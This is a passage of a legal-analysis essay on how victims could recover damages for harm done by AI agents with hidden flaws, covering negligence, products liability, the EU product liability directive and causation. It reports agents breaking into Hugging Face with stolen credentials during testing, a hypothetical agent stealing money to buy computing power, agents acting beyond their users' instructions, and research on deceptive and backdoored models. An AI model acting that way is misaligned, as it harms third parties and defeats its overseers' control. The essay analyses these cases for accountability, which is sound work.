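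Anti-hacking statutes cover more losses, but intent is again a problem. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue if it has lost at least $5,000, including the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring systems. But the statute covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorization, and Dickinson Wright considers this hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The firm also points out that the law treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. That argument attributes the agent's acts to OpenAI but does not show that OpenAI intended them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told The New York Times that the result could be "victims without perpetrators". A Senate bill announced on October 1 is meant to close this gap.

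For harms of this kind, s is close to zero even when everyone knows which developer was responsible. Suppose that half of the expected harm from a hidden flaw is financial loss that no court would compensate. The developer that expected to pay 39% of the harm would now expect to pay about 19%. It would still have some reason to fix the flaw, which could cause property damage on another occasion. But an intrusion that damages no property is a useful warning, and the developer can receive many of these warnings without paying any damages.

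### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan wants courts to fill the gap by extending negligence law. AI developers would have a duty to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a comparable person did them. In one of his examples, which is close to the Hugging Face case, a model repeatedly breaks into somebody's online database. It does no tangible damage, but the owner has to spend a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. A court could borrow the federal anti-hacking law's definition of what is forbidden and hold that the developer should have guarded against it. The owner would still have to prove that the developer was careless, but not that anyone at the company intended a break-in.

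He rejects broader versions of the duty. If everyone had to take care to avoid causing others financial loss, the limits on liability would disappear. Even a narrower duty not to make fraud possible would go too far, because a programming teacher could face a lawsuit whenever a former student used the lessons to defraud people online. The developer differs from the teacher because it made the agent, including the agent's tendency to misbehave.

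Ramakrishnan also points to promises that many developers have made to governments, including the US government, to guard against models behaving in this way. Ordinarily, a person can hold a developer to a statement only by showing that he or she relied on it, and Hugging Face could hardly show that it relied on these promises. Ramakrishnan answers that governments asked for them partly to protect potential victims, and may have held back from regulating because of them. This would extend existing law, as he accepts, and a cautious judge could easily decline to do so.

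Another way to fill the gap would be vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit at work. Ramakrishnan thinks this would fit AI models badly. It would also miss other careless companies, such as a testing firm that failed to check a model for fraudulent tendencies, because nobody would regard that firm as the model's employer.

His best precedent is *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The loss was purely financial, and the dissent argued that the established rule should have barred the claim. The majority let it proceed because the bank knew or should have known, from the employee's past behavior, that he might commit fraud.

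The new duty might not apply to the 2026 incidents, because Ramakrishnan mostly writes about agents that a developer *releases*, and OpenAI was still testing the agents that entered Hugging Face. He argues elsewhere in the article that negligence covers harm from models that escape during internal use, so he would presumably extend the duty to those models too, but a court would have to agree.

Whether an act would be a crime if a person did it is also sometimes unclear. Stealing credentials to enter a company's servers is plainly criminal. But during the July attack, the agent also used a web address that a customer of another company, Modal Labs, had left unsecured, and US courts have long disagreed about when using something open to the public counts as unauthorized access. Some hidden flaws would fall outside the duty. The purchasing agent that quietly favors one supplier may cost its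 user a great deal without doing anything that would be a crime or a tort in a human buyer. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might also borrow from other areas of law, such as contract, but the more they borrow, the closer they come to the general duty he rejects.

The reasoning in *Moore* also helps victims least when the flaw is well hidden. The bank had warning signs about its employee, and Bonta could point to more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI. A developer whose model breaks into a company for the first time, after passing every test, may have had no warning. Calo makes the same point about negligence generally, which depends on whether the company could have foreseen the harm. Even under the wider duty, the victim would need other evidence that the developer had been careless, and the developer would hold most of it.

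## Proving breach or defect when the flaw was hidden

Even when a victim knows whose model caused the damage and has a loss that courts recognize, the developer can argue that it did nothing wrong. That argument is plausible when the flaw got past the usual tests.

In this hypothetical example, a developer puts a new model through the same tests its competitors use, finds nothing alarming and sells access to it. A furniture maker uses an accounting agent built on the model. The agent needs more computing power to finish the year-end accounts, so it uses a login that a timber supplier's bookkeeper left in a shared file to take $80,000 from the supplier's bank account, and spends the money on cloud servers. Nobody told the agent to steal, and it had never stolen in a test. The supplier sues the developer.

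The supplier lost only money. If the court adopts the wider duty of care that Ramakrishnan proposes for such cases, the supplier must prove breach.

### Could the developer have foreseen a theft?

The supplier must show that a reasonable developer would have anticipated harm of this kind, but not that the developer could have predicted this particular theft. Ramakrishnan thinks that fraud by AI agents is already foreseeable, citing Järviniemi and Hubinger (2024), who found that leading models engaged in strategic deception in a simulated company without being pressed or instructed to. The 2026 incidents are stronger evidence because OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials against a real company. A developer that released an agent after July 2026 could hardly claim that it had never considered this risk.

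A developer that has published a plan for dealing with models that steal will struggle to persuade a jury that theft was unforeseeable, and two state laws require plans that cover such conduct. The safety frameworks required by California's SB 53 must address "catastrophic risk", which includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be "murder, assault, extortion, or theft" if a human had done it. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, requires protocols against "critical harm", which includes conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human had done it.

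But the laws are aimed at disasters. SB 53's definition covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, so the developer did not violate the law by failing to prevent an $80,000 theft. The supplier can use SB 53 only as evidence that the developer knew about the general risk.

A developer that knows some models steal has reason to check its own model, even though its own model may not steal. The dispute is then over how thoroughly the developer should have checked.

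### How much testing was enough?

The developer's best evidence is that it ran the tests that other developers run. Following an industry's custom counts in a defendant's favor, but it is not conclusive. The leading case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs at fault, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

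The supplier therefore needs to identify a precaution, like the radio, that was available and that the industry should have adopted. It might suggest a simulation in which the agent works on a long accounting job with other people's logins within reach. Suppose that customers will give the agent a million jobs and that it steals $80,000 in one of every 100,000. The expected harm is then ten thefts totaling $800,000. If the simulation has a 50% chance of revealing the flaw, it prevents $400,000 of harm on average. Skipping it was therefore careless under the Hand formula if it would have cost $300,000.

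If a reasonable developer would have put the rate at one job in a million, the simulation would prevent only $40,000 of harm, and skipping it was reasonable. Nobody knew the true rate before release. The developer will say its estimate was sensible at the time, and the supplier will say it was too low because the developer hadn't looked. Jurors who know about the theft may also find it hard to judge the estimate by what people knew before it.

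It is also uncertain whether the simulation would have exposed the flaw. In the coding experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the flaw stayed almost invisible until testers added the right cue. If the accounting agent steals only when it runs short of computing power near the end of a long job, a reasonable set of simulations might have missed the theft.

The jury does not need to understand how the model works inside. Ramakrishnan points out that courts look at company policies, release decisions and accident rates in suits against carmakers, and that they can decide whether an employer failed to supervise an employee without a neuroscientist explaining the employee's brain. Abraham and Sharkey also argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that courts can often avoid having to explain the "black box" by using objective standards, such as whether the defendant behaved reasonably. Henderson (2026)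 agrees in *Rethinking Robot Liability* that negligence and products liability are flexible enough to handle most harms from AI.

This approach works best when the developer's records show haste. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenage boy's suicide, his estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation of GPT-4o into a week to launch before Google did, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted more time. If the accounting agent's developer has emails showing similar haste, the supplier has a good case. If the records show that the developer was careful but unlucky, the supplier may well lose. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if even reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents.

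Plaintiffs also need an expert witness to explain the records to the jury. According to Ramakrishnan, they may have trouble finding one, because former employees of the big developers founded many of the leading independent testing organizations and make up much of their staff. Some of these people probably still own shares in their old employers. The organizations also rely on developers' goodwill for access to models, so they could lose their work by testifying against a developer. He thinks academics also have strong incentives to stay on good terms with the industry.

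### Is a model a product?

In a products liability claim, the supplier would have to show that the model was a product and that it was defective, but would not have to identify a careless decision.

The best-known ruling on whether an AI chatbot is a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), which arose from a teenager's suicide. A federal trial court in Florida held that the company's chatbot was a product and refused to dismiss the case. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle the case and four related lawsuits, so an appeals court is unlikely to review the ruling.

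Courts disagree about whether other software is a product. Ramakrishnan lists a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025 and a federal court in California that did the same for some features of social media platforms in 2023. But a California state court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, though it allowed negligence claims against them. Ramakrishnan writes that no state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would let people sue AI developers under federal law on products liability principles.

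Winning this point might not help the timber supplier much, because products liability, like negligence, mainly covers harm to people and property. The remaining questions about defects matter more if the agent also injures someone or destroys property.

### Models that the developer never sold

Products liability applies only to companies that sell or otherwise distribute a product. If the developer had kept the accounting agent for its own finance department and the agent had stolen from the same supplier, the supplier would have no products liability claim, because the developer would have sold nothing. The same is true of the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face during internal testing. A company that lends a dangerous model to a trusted outside tester, or lets somebody steal it, has not sold it either.

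Courts have already extended products liability to some transactions that are not sales, such as leases. Ramakrishnan thinks extending it to internal use would be much more aggressive, because internal use involves no distribution. A broader definition of distribution could also make the wrong people liable. If giving away a model for no commercial purpose counted as distributing a product, a hobbyist who built a free app on it might become liable for its defects, because products liability reaches everyone in the chain of distribution.

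Negligence law requires a developer to take reasonable care whether it sells a model, tests it or uses it to do its own accounts.

### What a safer design would have been

A manufacturing defect is a flaw in one item, such as a cracked bottle. The tendency to steal is in every copy of the accounting model, so the supplier would have to argue instead that the design is defective.

Under the risk-utility test, courts compare the design's risks with its benefits. Many states require the plaintiff to propose a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. California's standard jury instruction is friendlier to plaintiffs. They must prove that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under either rule, the jury will consider whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have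 cost.

Asking for an alternative design is awkward when the flaw is a hidden disposition, because a developer does not choose each of a model's tendencies the way a carmaker chooses where to put the fuel tank. The obvious alternative to a model that steals is the same model without the tendency to steal, but the supplier can't say how the developer should have built it. Its real complaint is that the developer didn't test enough, which concerns the process and not the design. Ramakrishnan worries that asking jurors about "an alternative design" would confuse them in such cases. Under the standard negligence instruction, jurors simply decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted.

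Some alternatives do fit the test. The system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, is plausibly part of the design. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor who supports using products liability, argues that plaintiffs can also point to how the developer cleaned the training data and tested the model. If the supplier's experts found thousands of examples of theft in the training data, they could propose a model trained without those examples.

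The most practical alternative design may be a safeguard around the model. The developer could have added software that blocks the agent from moving money out of accounts its user doesn't own. The supplier could describe that design precisely, and a jury could weigh its cost, which would probably be low, without anyone finding the flaw. But relying on this alternative gives the developer more reason to restrict what the agent can do than to find out why it steals.

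Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The test is hard to apply here because the supplier was not the consumer. The furniture maker was, and it lost nothing, even though nobody expects accounting software to steal from a supplier. Ramakrishnan objects that products liability puts consumers' interests ahead of those of other people the product affects. He also notes that, in most cases where courts have used the test, the accident was so plainly wrong that it was itself good evidence of negligence.

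### When the behavior is evidence enough

Suppose the brakes of a new car fail on the drive home from the dealer, and the crash destroys them. In many states, the driver can still take a defect claim to a jury, because new brakes do not normally fail. Lawyers call this the malfunction doctrine. Negligence law has an older equivalent called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, the patient does not have to show exactly what went wrong in the operating room.

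One traditional version of *res ipsa* requires that the thing that caused the injury was under the defendant's exclusive control. This fits AI agents poorly because the developer, the deployer and the user all influence what an agent does. A more flexible version requires that such accidents ordinarily happen because somebody in the defendant's position was negligent. Ramakrishnan wants courts to build on this version with a doctrine of behavioral malfunction, which would clarify when a model's conduct is evidence of the developer's breach.

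The supplier would first prove what the agent did, that it caused the loss, and that the conduct was clearly flawed. Ramakrishnan gives two definitions of a malfunction. Under one, a model malfunctions if it behaves much as a human agent would and does something harmful that would be seriously unlawful for a human, such as a crime. Under the other, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation of its user or of other people. Taking $80,000 with somebody else's login meets both definitions.

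The judge would then let the case go to the jury, even if the supplier had no expert and no other evidence of carelessness. The supplier would have met its burden of production, meaning it had offered enough evidence for a jury to decide the point. The jury could conclude from the theft alone that the developer was careless, but it wouldn't have to.

Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version that shifts the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The jury would have to find breach unless the developer proved that it had probably taken reasonable care.

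| On the question of breach | Ordinary negligence | Malfunction doctrine | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier must show | Something the developer carelessly did or failed to do | The agent's clearly flawed behavior | The agent's clearly flawed behavior |
| The supplier shows this, and the developer offers no evidence | The jury may decide either way | The jury may decide either way | The supplier wins |
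| The jury finds the evidence evenly balanced | The developer wins | The developer wins | The supplier wins |

The developer can answer in several ways. It might show that the furniture maker had told the agent to get the money by any means, or that the deployer had retrained the model. It might argue that the agent reasonably mistook the login for one it had permission to use. Or it might accept that the agent malfunctioned and use its records to show what it had tested, what it had found and why it thought the model was safe. Records of alignment work that no customer ever saw would then be useful evidence in court.

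In California, the developer could not blame the agent's autonomy, because a 2025 state law, AB 316, bars that defense. Without that law, a court might find the defense persuasive, since a careless defendant is sometimes excused when another person's independent crime caused the harm. Even under AB 316, the supplier must still prove its case, and the developer can still argue that it could not have foreseen the theft.

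### How strong the inference is

Ramakrishnan's doctrine rests on the inference that if a model does something outrageous, the developer probably either skipped a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew about the risk and released the model anyway. The strength of this inference depends on how often careful developers' models also do outrageous things.

Suppose that half of developers are careless, and that in a given year 5% of the careless developers and 1% of the careful ones have a model that steals. Then five out of six developers with such a model are careless, and the theft is good evidence of breach. Now suppose that the flaw is so well hidden that careful testing rarely finds it, and the rate among careful developers is 4%. Then only five in nine developers with such a model are careless. If four out of five developers are careful, that share falls below one in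 four, and a jury that relied on the theft alone would usually blame a careful company.

The doctrine is weakest for flaws that nobody could reasonably have found, which include some of the most worrying kinds of latent misalignment. It gets stronger as testing improves, because a theft is then stronger evidence that the developer did not test properly. The developer also knows far more than the supplier about whether the flaw could have been found, which is a good reason to require the developer to explain.

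The doctrine could greatly affect what developers spend. In the earlier calculation, when plaintiffs had a 60% chance of winning in court, the developer's expected share of the harm, s, was 39%, just too low for it to buy the $40 million alignment program. If the doctrine raised that chance to 80%, s would be 52%, and the developer would buy the program.

One objection is that plaintiffs who can win without investigating may not investigate. Some scholars value negligence suits because they reveal how a company weighed risks and what its staff said, and because the resulting publicity can deter companies more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan replies that it is wrong to make an injured person with a strong case spend more money for the public's benefit. He adds that plaintiffs still have a reason to investigate, since evidence of bad conduct tends to increase what juries award. The complaints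 against OpenAI give many details about rushed testing, which supports this point.

### A harm that does not look like a malfunction

A theft is easy to recognize, but many hidden flaws would look like ordinary errors of judgment. Suppose a health insurer offers customers an AI agent that tells them whether to see a doctor. The underlying model has a hidden tendency to play down symptoms. Of every 100 patients who report a certain set of warning signs, experienced nurses would send 85 to a hospital, but the agent sends only 70. It reassures one man, who has a stroke the next day.

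The man's injury is physical, so the developer clearly owed him a duty of care. But a nurse who gave the same advice would have committed no crime, and may not even have been careless. People expect sound medical advice but know that nurses and doctors sometimes miss things. To the man's lawyer, the AI's answer looks sensible but turned out to be wrong, and a judge would probably not call it a malfunction.

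The flaw shows up only in the pattern across thousands of conversations, whose records the insurer and the developer hold. To prove breach, the man would need those records, a statistician and an expert on model testing. The malfunction doctrine would have spared him that expense. The design tests would not help much either, because the developer would point out that the agent sends many people to a hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and because consumers have no clear idea of how often such an agent should be right.

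Under the doctrine, then, a developer gains more from removing behavior that would shock a jury than from removing a subtle bias, even if the bias injures more people.

### The European Union's directive

The EU takes a different approach to the problem of proof in Directive 2024/2853 on product liability, which is due to apply to products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. The directive explicitly covers software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the directive also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

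The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that courts will consider, among other things, whether the product can keep learning after release.

The directive also lets a claimant who shows that a claim is plausible ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that Germany's version goes further and will also let courts order disclosure from suppliers, software providers and regulators that aren't parties to the case. A court-appointed expert can examine source code or training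 data without showing them to the other side, at least at first. Defendants may have to compile information they already hold into new documents. The man with the stroke could use these rules to get the statistics on the agent's advice.

Courts will also presume a defect if a product plainly failed to work as it should in normal use, as *Wist een software-update je foto's?*, from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, explains. This resembles Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, but it concerns the product's defect, not the company's care. If a case is so technical that the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving a defect, the court may presume one. That would help the stroke victim more than the malfunction rule would. Similar presumptions cover causation, and the manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

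### A flaw that science could not find

The directive lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect. This development risk defense may be the most important part of the directive for AI developers.

The test is objective, so it doesn't matter that this developer didn't know how to find the flaw. In the experiment with poisoned fish recipes, the developer might never have guessed that it should ask about a fishing trip, but an ordinary question about one would have exposed the flaw. A claimant would argue that the defect was therefore discoverable. The developer would answer that, with endless possible questions, a flaw that testers could find only by luck was undiscoverable in practice. It could also cite Santos-Grueiro's proof about the limits of testing, but that proof concerns certifying good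 models, and the claimant needs only to show that a test could have exposed this bad one.

The defense may also get harder to use over time. Eversheds Sutherland notes that it depends on what is known while the product is under the manufacturer's control, as well as at release. A developer that runs its models on its own servers might therefore have to keep checking old ones with new methods.

EU states can exclude or limit the defense. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will keep its longstanding exclusion, so a Finnish victim could recover even if nobody could have found the flaw. Hungary limits the defense for medicines, and Germany makes an exception for genetic engineering. States can also exclude it for specific product categories, but Reed Smith's summary doesn't indicate that any state has done so for AI.

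### Which states are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states were supposed to have in place by December 9, 2026. By late November, at least four had finished theirs.

| State | Position by late November 2026 | Notable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Hungary | Adopted in December 2025 | Limits the development risk defense for medicines |
| Lithuania | Adopted in June 2026 | None reported |
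| Croatia | Adopted by July 2026 | None reported |
| Germany | Published on October 27, 2026 | Disclosure by third parties |
| Sweden | Parliamentary committee in favor, with a vote planned for November 25 | Lower threshold for presuming a defect |
| Finland | Draft law, as of late summer | No development risk defense; lower threshold for presuming a defect |

The Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the proposed starting date for Sweden's new product liability law, more than three weeks after the directive's deadline. Sweden and Finland both propose to drop the word "excessive" from the rule on difficulties of proof. Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed, because the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. In late summer, Reed Smith found no public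 sign of progress on implementing the directive in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

### What the directive leaves out

The timber supplier would get nothing under the directive, because only people can claim, not companies. The French outlet ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the seller of an AI agent will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money they lose. If the agent had emptied a retired teacher's savings account, she would have no claim either. If it had deleted her family photographs, she could claim the cost of recovering them. The directive also covers only products put on the market or into service, so an agent that escapes during internal testing would probably fall outside it, as it would in the United States.

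In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have given claimants easier access to evidence and a presumption about causation, but the Commission has since withdrawn it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that this year's incidents with AI agents have revived calls for such a law, partly because some of them happened before any commercial release. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring it back. One Green member said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

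Italy has gone ahead alone with Decree 160/2026, in force since September 30. According to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*, the decree gives people harmed by an AI system access to evidence, a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut, and the right to sue the defendant's liability insurer directly. An Italian claimant who relies on fault would still have to show that the developer was careless, but would have a better chance of seeing the records that could prove it.

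## Proving that the missing precaution caused the harm

Suppose the timber supplier convinces a jury that the developer was careless to skip the simulation, which would have had a 50% chance of exposing the accounting agent's tendency to steal. The supplier can still lose, because it must also prove that this carelessness led to the theft. The usual standard in civil cases is "more likely than not", meaning a probability above 50%, so a 50% chance is just short of enough.

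### Three questions about cause

Causation raises three separate questions here, though lawyers often treat it as one element of a claim. Did the agent's act cause the supplier's loss? Did that act come from a tendency in the model, rather than from the user's instructions, the deployer's settings or chance? And would the simulation have prevented the theft? Scholars call the requirement behind the third question tortious-aspect causation, because the plaintiff has to connect the harm to whatever made the defendant's conduct wrongful. The second question matters because a search for hidden tendencies would not have stopped a theft that the user ordered.

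When an agent steals money, a court can easily settle whether its act caused the loss, because bank records show the money leaving the account. Causation is much harder to settle when a model does harm by talking to somebody.

### Why the agent did it

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a real case in which it is hard to separate the user's instructions from the agent's own choices. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He had never mentioned a sponsorship, but his request was broad enough to leave room to argue about which methods it covered.

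Yao thinks courts should look for the answer in the interaction log, the record of the user's instructions and the agent's steps. The log can show where the agent departed from the task its user had authorized. Yao considers it futile to try to work out what the user privately meant. Yao also sees no use in looking inside the neural network, because the science of interpreting models is not yet reliable enough for a court. Yao would make keeping these logs part of the developer's duty of care.

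The log may also implicate the person who set up the agent. In another of Yao's cases, a coding agent published a personal attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work. The operator had reportedly given it broad freedom to blog and did not review the post before it was published. If the supplier's case had similar facts, the developer would blame the operator's settings.

A developer might also argue that the user jailbroke the model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a developer using this defense would have to prove who the user was and that the jailbreak happened, and possibly that the developer's safeguards were good enough.

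Chance is harder to rule out from a log, because a model's output is partly random and the same model in the same situation may steal once and never again. But experts can rerun an AI agent, unlike a dishonest bookkeeper. The UK AI Security Institute reran Mythos 5 while changing what the model knew about its target. In a hypothetical test of the accounting agent, experts restart it 1,000 times from the moment before the theft, and it steals in 180 runs. It steals about as often under another deployer's settings, but never when it has plenty of computing power. These results would suggest that the model itself has a tendency to steal when computing power is short.

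These reruns also help show whether testing would have exposed the flaw. If the skipped simulation had included such a shortage and run the agent 100 times, it would almost certainly have caught an 18% tendency to steal. If the agent steals in only one run in 1,000, 100 runs would have had less than a 10% chance of catching it, and the developer would have needed about 700 runs for a better than even chance.

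### Why the missing precaution is the hardest part

If a factory leaves the guard off a saw, an engineer can say with some confidence whether a guard would have saved the worker's hand. An alignment audit, which searches a model for hidden goals or tendencies, does not prevent harm by itself. An audit would have prevented the theft only if the auditors had found the flaw, the developer had acted on their report, and the fix had worked. Suppose the chances were 80%, 90% and 65%. Each step was more likely than not to succeed, but the chance that all three would have succeeded is 47%. The supplier must show that an audit would more likely than not have prevented the theft, so it loses.

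The last step is a real worry, since retraining did not fully remove the flaw that Dubiński and colleagues had planted.

The better hidden a flaw is, the easier it is for the developer to argue that the missing audit would not have found it. Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine helps the plaintiff prove breach, but the plaintiff must still prove causation.

A plaintiff could avoid having to prove that the missing precaution caused the harm by alleging a different careless act. Ramakrishnan argues that a court can find a developer negligent for releasing a model at all if the remaining risk is too large. Causation is then easy to prove, because the agent could not have stolen anything if the developer had never released it. But the jury would have to decide that the model was too dangerous to release, which is a demanding finding for a case about an $80,000 theft.

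### A 40% audit and a 60% audit

In this invented example, a model has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that will do $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. The developer can pay for an audit. Assume that a court would know the chance that the audit would have prevented the harm, would consider it careless to skip the audit, and would not hold a developer that ran the audit liable for a flaw it missed.

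If the audit had a 40% chance of catching and removing the flaw, the victims could not show that it would probably have prevented the harm, and they would recover nothing. If it had a 60% chance, they would recover the full $100 million, even though the harm would still have had a 40% chance of happening.

| Chance that the audit catches the flaw | Harm the audit prevents, on average | Damages the audit saves the developer, under "more likely than not" | Damages it saves under proportional liability |
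|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 million | 0 | $2 million |
| 40% | $4 million | 0 | $4 million |
| 60% | $6 million | $10 million | $6 million |
| 80% | $8 million | $10 million | $8 million |

A $3 million audit with a 40% chance of success is worth its price to society, but buying it does not reduce the damages the developer would owe. At a 60% chance, the audit saves the developer more in damages than it is worth to society. This excess incentive matters less than the missing incentive at 40%, because a court applying the Hand formula would not find a developer negligent for skipping an audit that cost more than the harm it was expected to prevent.

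The same problem affects the $40 million alignment program described earlier, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm from 2% to 1%. If the developer skips the program and the harm occurs, the chance that the program would have prevented it is exactly 50%, so a negligence claim would fail even if the victims could trace the harm perfectly and the developer could pay in full. If the program cut the risk to 0.9%, that chance would be 55%, and the developer would owe the whole $10 billion.

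Any measure that lowers the risk by less than half has this problem when a developer considers it alone. Several measures together can lower the risk by more than half. Suppose there are three tests, and each would catch 30% of the flaws that the others miss. If the developer skips all three, the victims can argue that the three together would have had a 66% chance of catching the flaw. If it runs one, the two missing tests would have had a 51% chance. If it runs two, the missing test would have had only a 30% chance, and the developer owes nothing. The threat of damages therefore gives it a reason to run two tests, but not the third, however cheap the third is.

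Jurors would rarely see such exact figures, and they may not apply the rule mechanically. In some states, accident victims recover nothing if they were more than half to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports Best and Donohue's finding that juries in those states were less likely to put a victim's share of the blame above half than juries in states where damages fall gradually as that share rises. The finding is about blame, not causation, but it suggests that a sympathetic jury might decide that an audit with a 45% chance of working would "probably" have worked. A developer could not safely assume that it would owe nothing for skipping one.

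### Paying in proportion

Under proportional liability, the developer would pay the harm multiplied by the chance that the missing precaution would have prevented it. If it skipped the 40% audit and the harm occurred, it would owe $40 million. Since the harm has a 10% chance of occurring, running the audit would save the developer $4 million on average, which is also the average harm the audit prevents. The developer would also have a reason to run the third test, if it was cheap enough.

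Many US courts do something similar in medical cases. If a doctor carelessly misses a tumor and the patient's chance of survival falls from 40% to 20%, the patient or the family may recover damages for the lost chance, even though the patient would probably have died anyway. Kenneth Simons (2024), in an article that Ramakrishnan cites, asks whether this is a new tort, a new kind of injury or a new rule of causation. Courts have mostly limited these claims to medicine.

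It works there partly because doctors have survival statistics for large numbers of patients with similar tumors. Nobody has comparable figures for hidden flaws in AI models. Experts would argue over whether an audit had a 15% or a 45% chance of success, and in the example above that difference would be worth $30 million.

Proportional liability would also do little for victims with small claims. If the missing simulation had a 40% chance of stopping the $80,000 theft, the timber supplier would receive $32,000, which might not cover its expert witness's fee. Proportional liability works best when the harm is large or when many victims can sue together.

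### Easing the burden of proof

Weil would solve the problem with strict liability. As Ramakrishnan describes Weil's argument, the victim of a model's dangerous advice might prove that the developer carelessly skipped some testing, but would still have to prove that more testing would have prevented the injury. That may be very difficult because AI models are so opaque. Strict liability would remove that requirement. In the invented example, the developer would expect to pay $10 million without the 40% audit and $6 million with it, so the audit would again save $4 million.

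Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often made causation easier to prove when the ordinary rule would leave a whole group of deserving plaintiffs without compensation. Some of his examples fit a missing audit better than others.

The *heeding presumption* applies when a company fails to warn people about a danger. It is hard for an injured person to prove that they would have read and followed a warning that was never given, so courts allow the jury to presume it. An equivalent for AI would be to presume that a developer that found a serious flaw, such as a tendency to steal, would have fixed it or held the model back. The developer could rebut this only by arguing that it would have released the model anyway, which few companies would want to tell a jury. But the presumption would not help prove that an audit would have found the flaw.

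*Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998) comes closer. Doctors at a naval hospital prescribed a woman twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. It was hard to show that the overdose caused the disease, because the drug might have done so even at the proper dose. The judge was Guido Calabresi, whose work on the cost of accidents came up earlier. He held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it.

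An alignment audit is meant to reduce the chance that a model will do something like stealing, so a theft that follows a skipped audit seems to fit Calabresi's rule. The rule sets no minimum for how likely the precaution was to work, which is part of its appeal but also a weakness. A jury could award full damages because the developer skipped a test with a 10% chance of working, if the test was so cheap that skipping it was careless. Ramakrishnan accepts that Calabresi's version may be especially friendly to plaintiffs, though he finds milder versions throughout negligence law.

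*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned DES, a drug that many companies had sold to pregnant women whose daughters developed cancer years later. The daughters could not tell which company had made the pills their mothers took, so the California Supreme Court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer according to its market share. This approach might help victims who cannot identify which AI model harmed them, but AI models are not interchangeable like DES pills, and one developer's model may be far more dangerous than another's. *Sindell* is more useful as a precedent for proportional liability, since each company pays in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm.

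Workers in asbestos cases faced a similar difficulty, because they had often breathed fibers from several companies' products and could not prove whose fibers had caused their cancer. Ramakrishnan considers these cases by far the most important in practice, and writes that courts "radically reconfigured" the proof of causation, sometimes without clearly admitting it. The cases show that courts will relax the rules of proof for a large group of victims. But everybody involved knew that breathing less asbestos lowers the risk of cancer, whereas experts may disagree about whether a particular alignment audit works at all.

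The best fit may be *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which Ramakrishnan mentions only in a footnote. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A lifeguard might have saved them and would also have been a witness. Similarly, a developer that skips an audit is partly responsible for the lack of evidence about what the audit would have found.

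Ramakrishnan adds that juries usually decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness tends to help prove both. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a sailor fell overboard, and his shipmates noticed he was missing more than five hours after they had last seen him. The captain did not turn back to search. Nobody could show that a search would have saved the sailor, but the appeals court made the shipowner pay in full.

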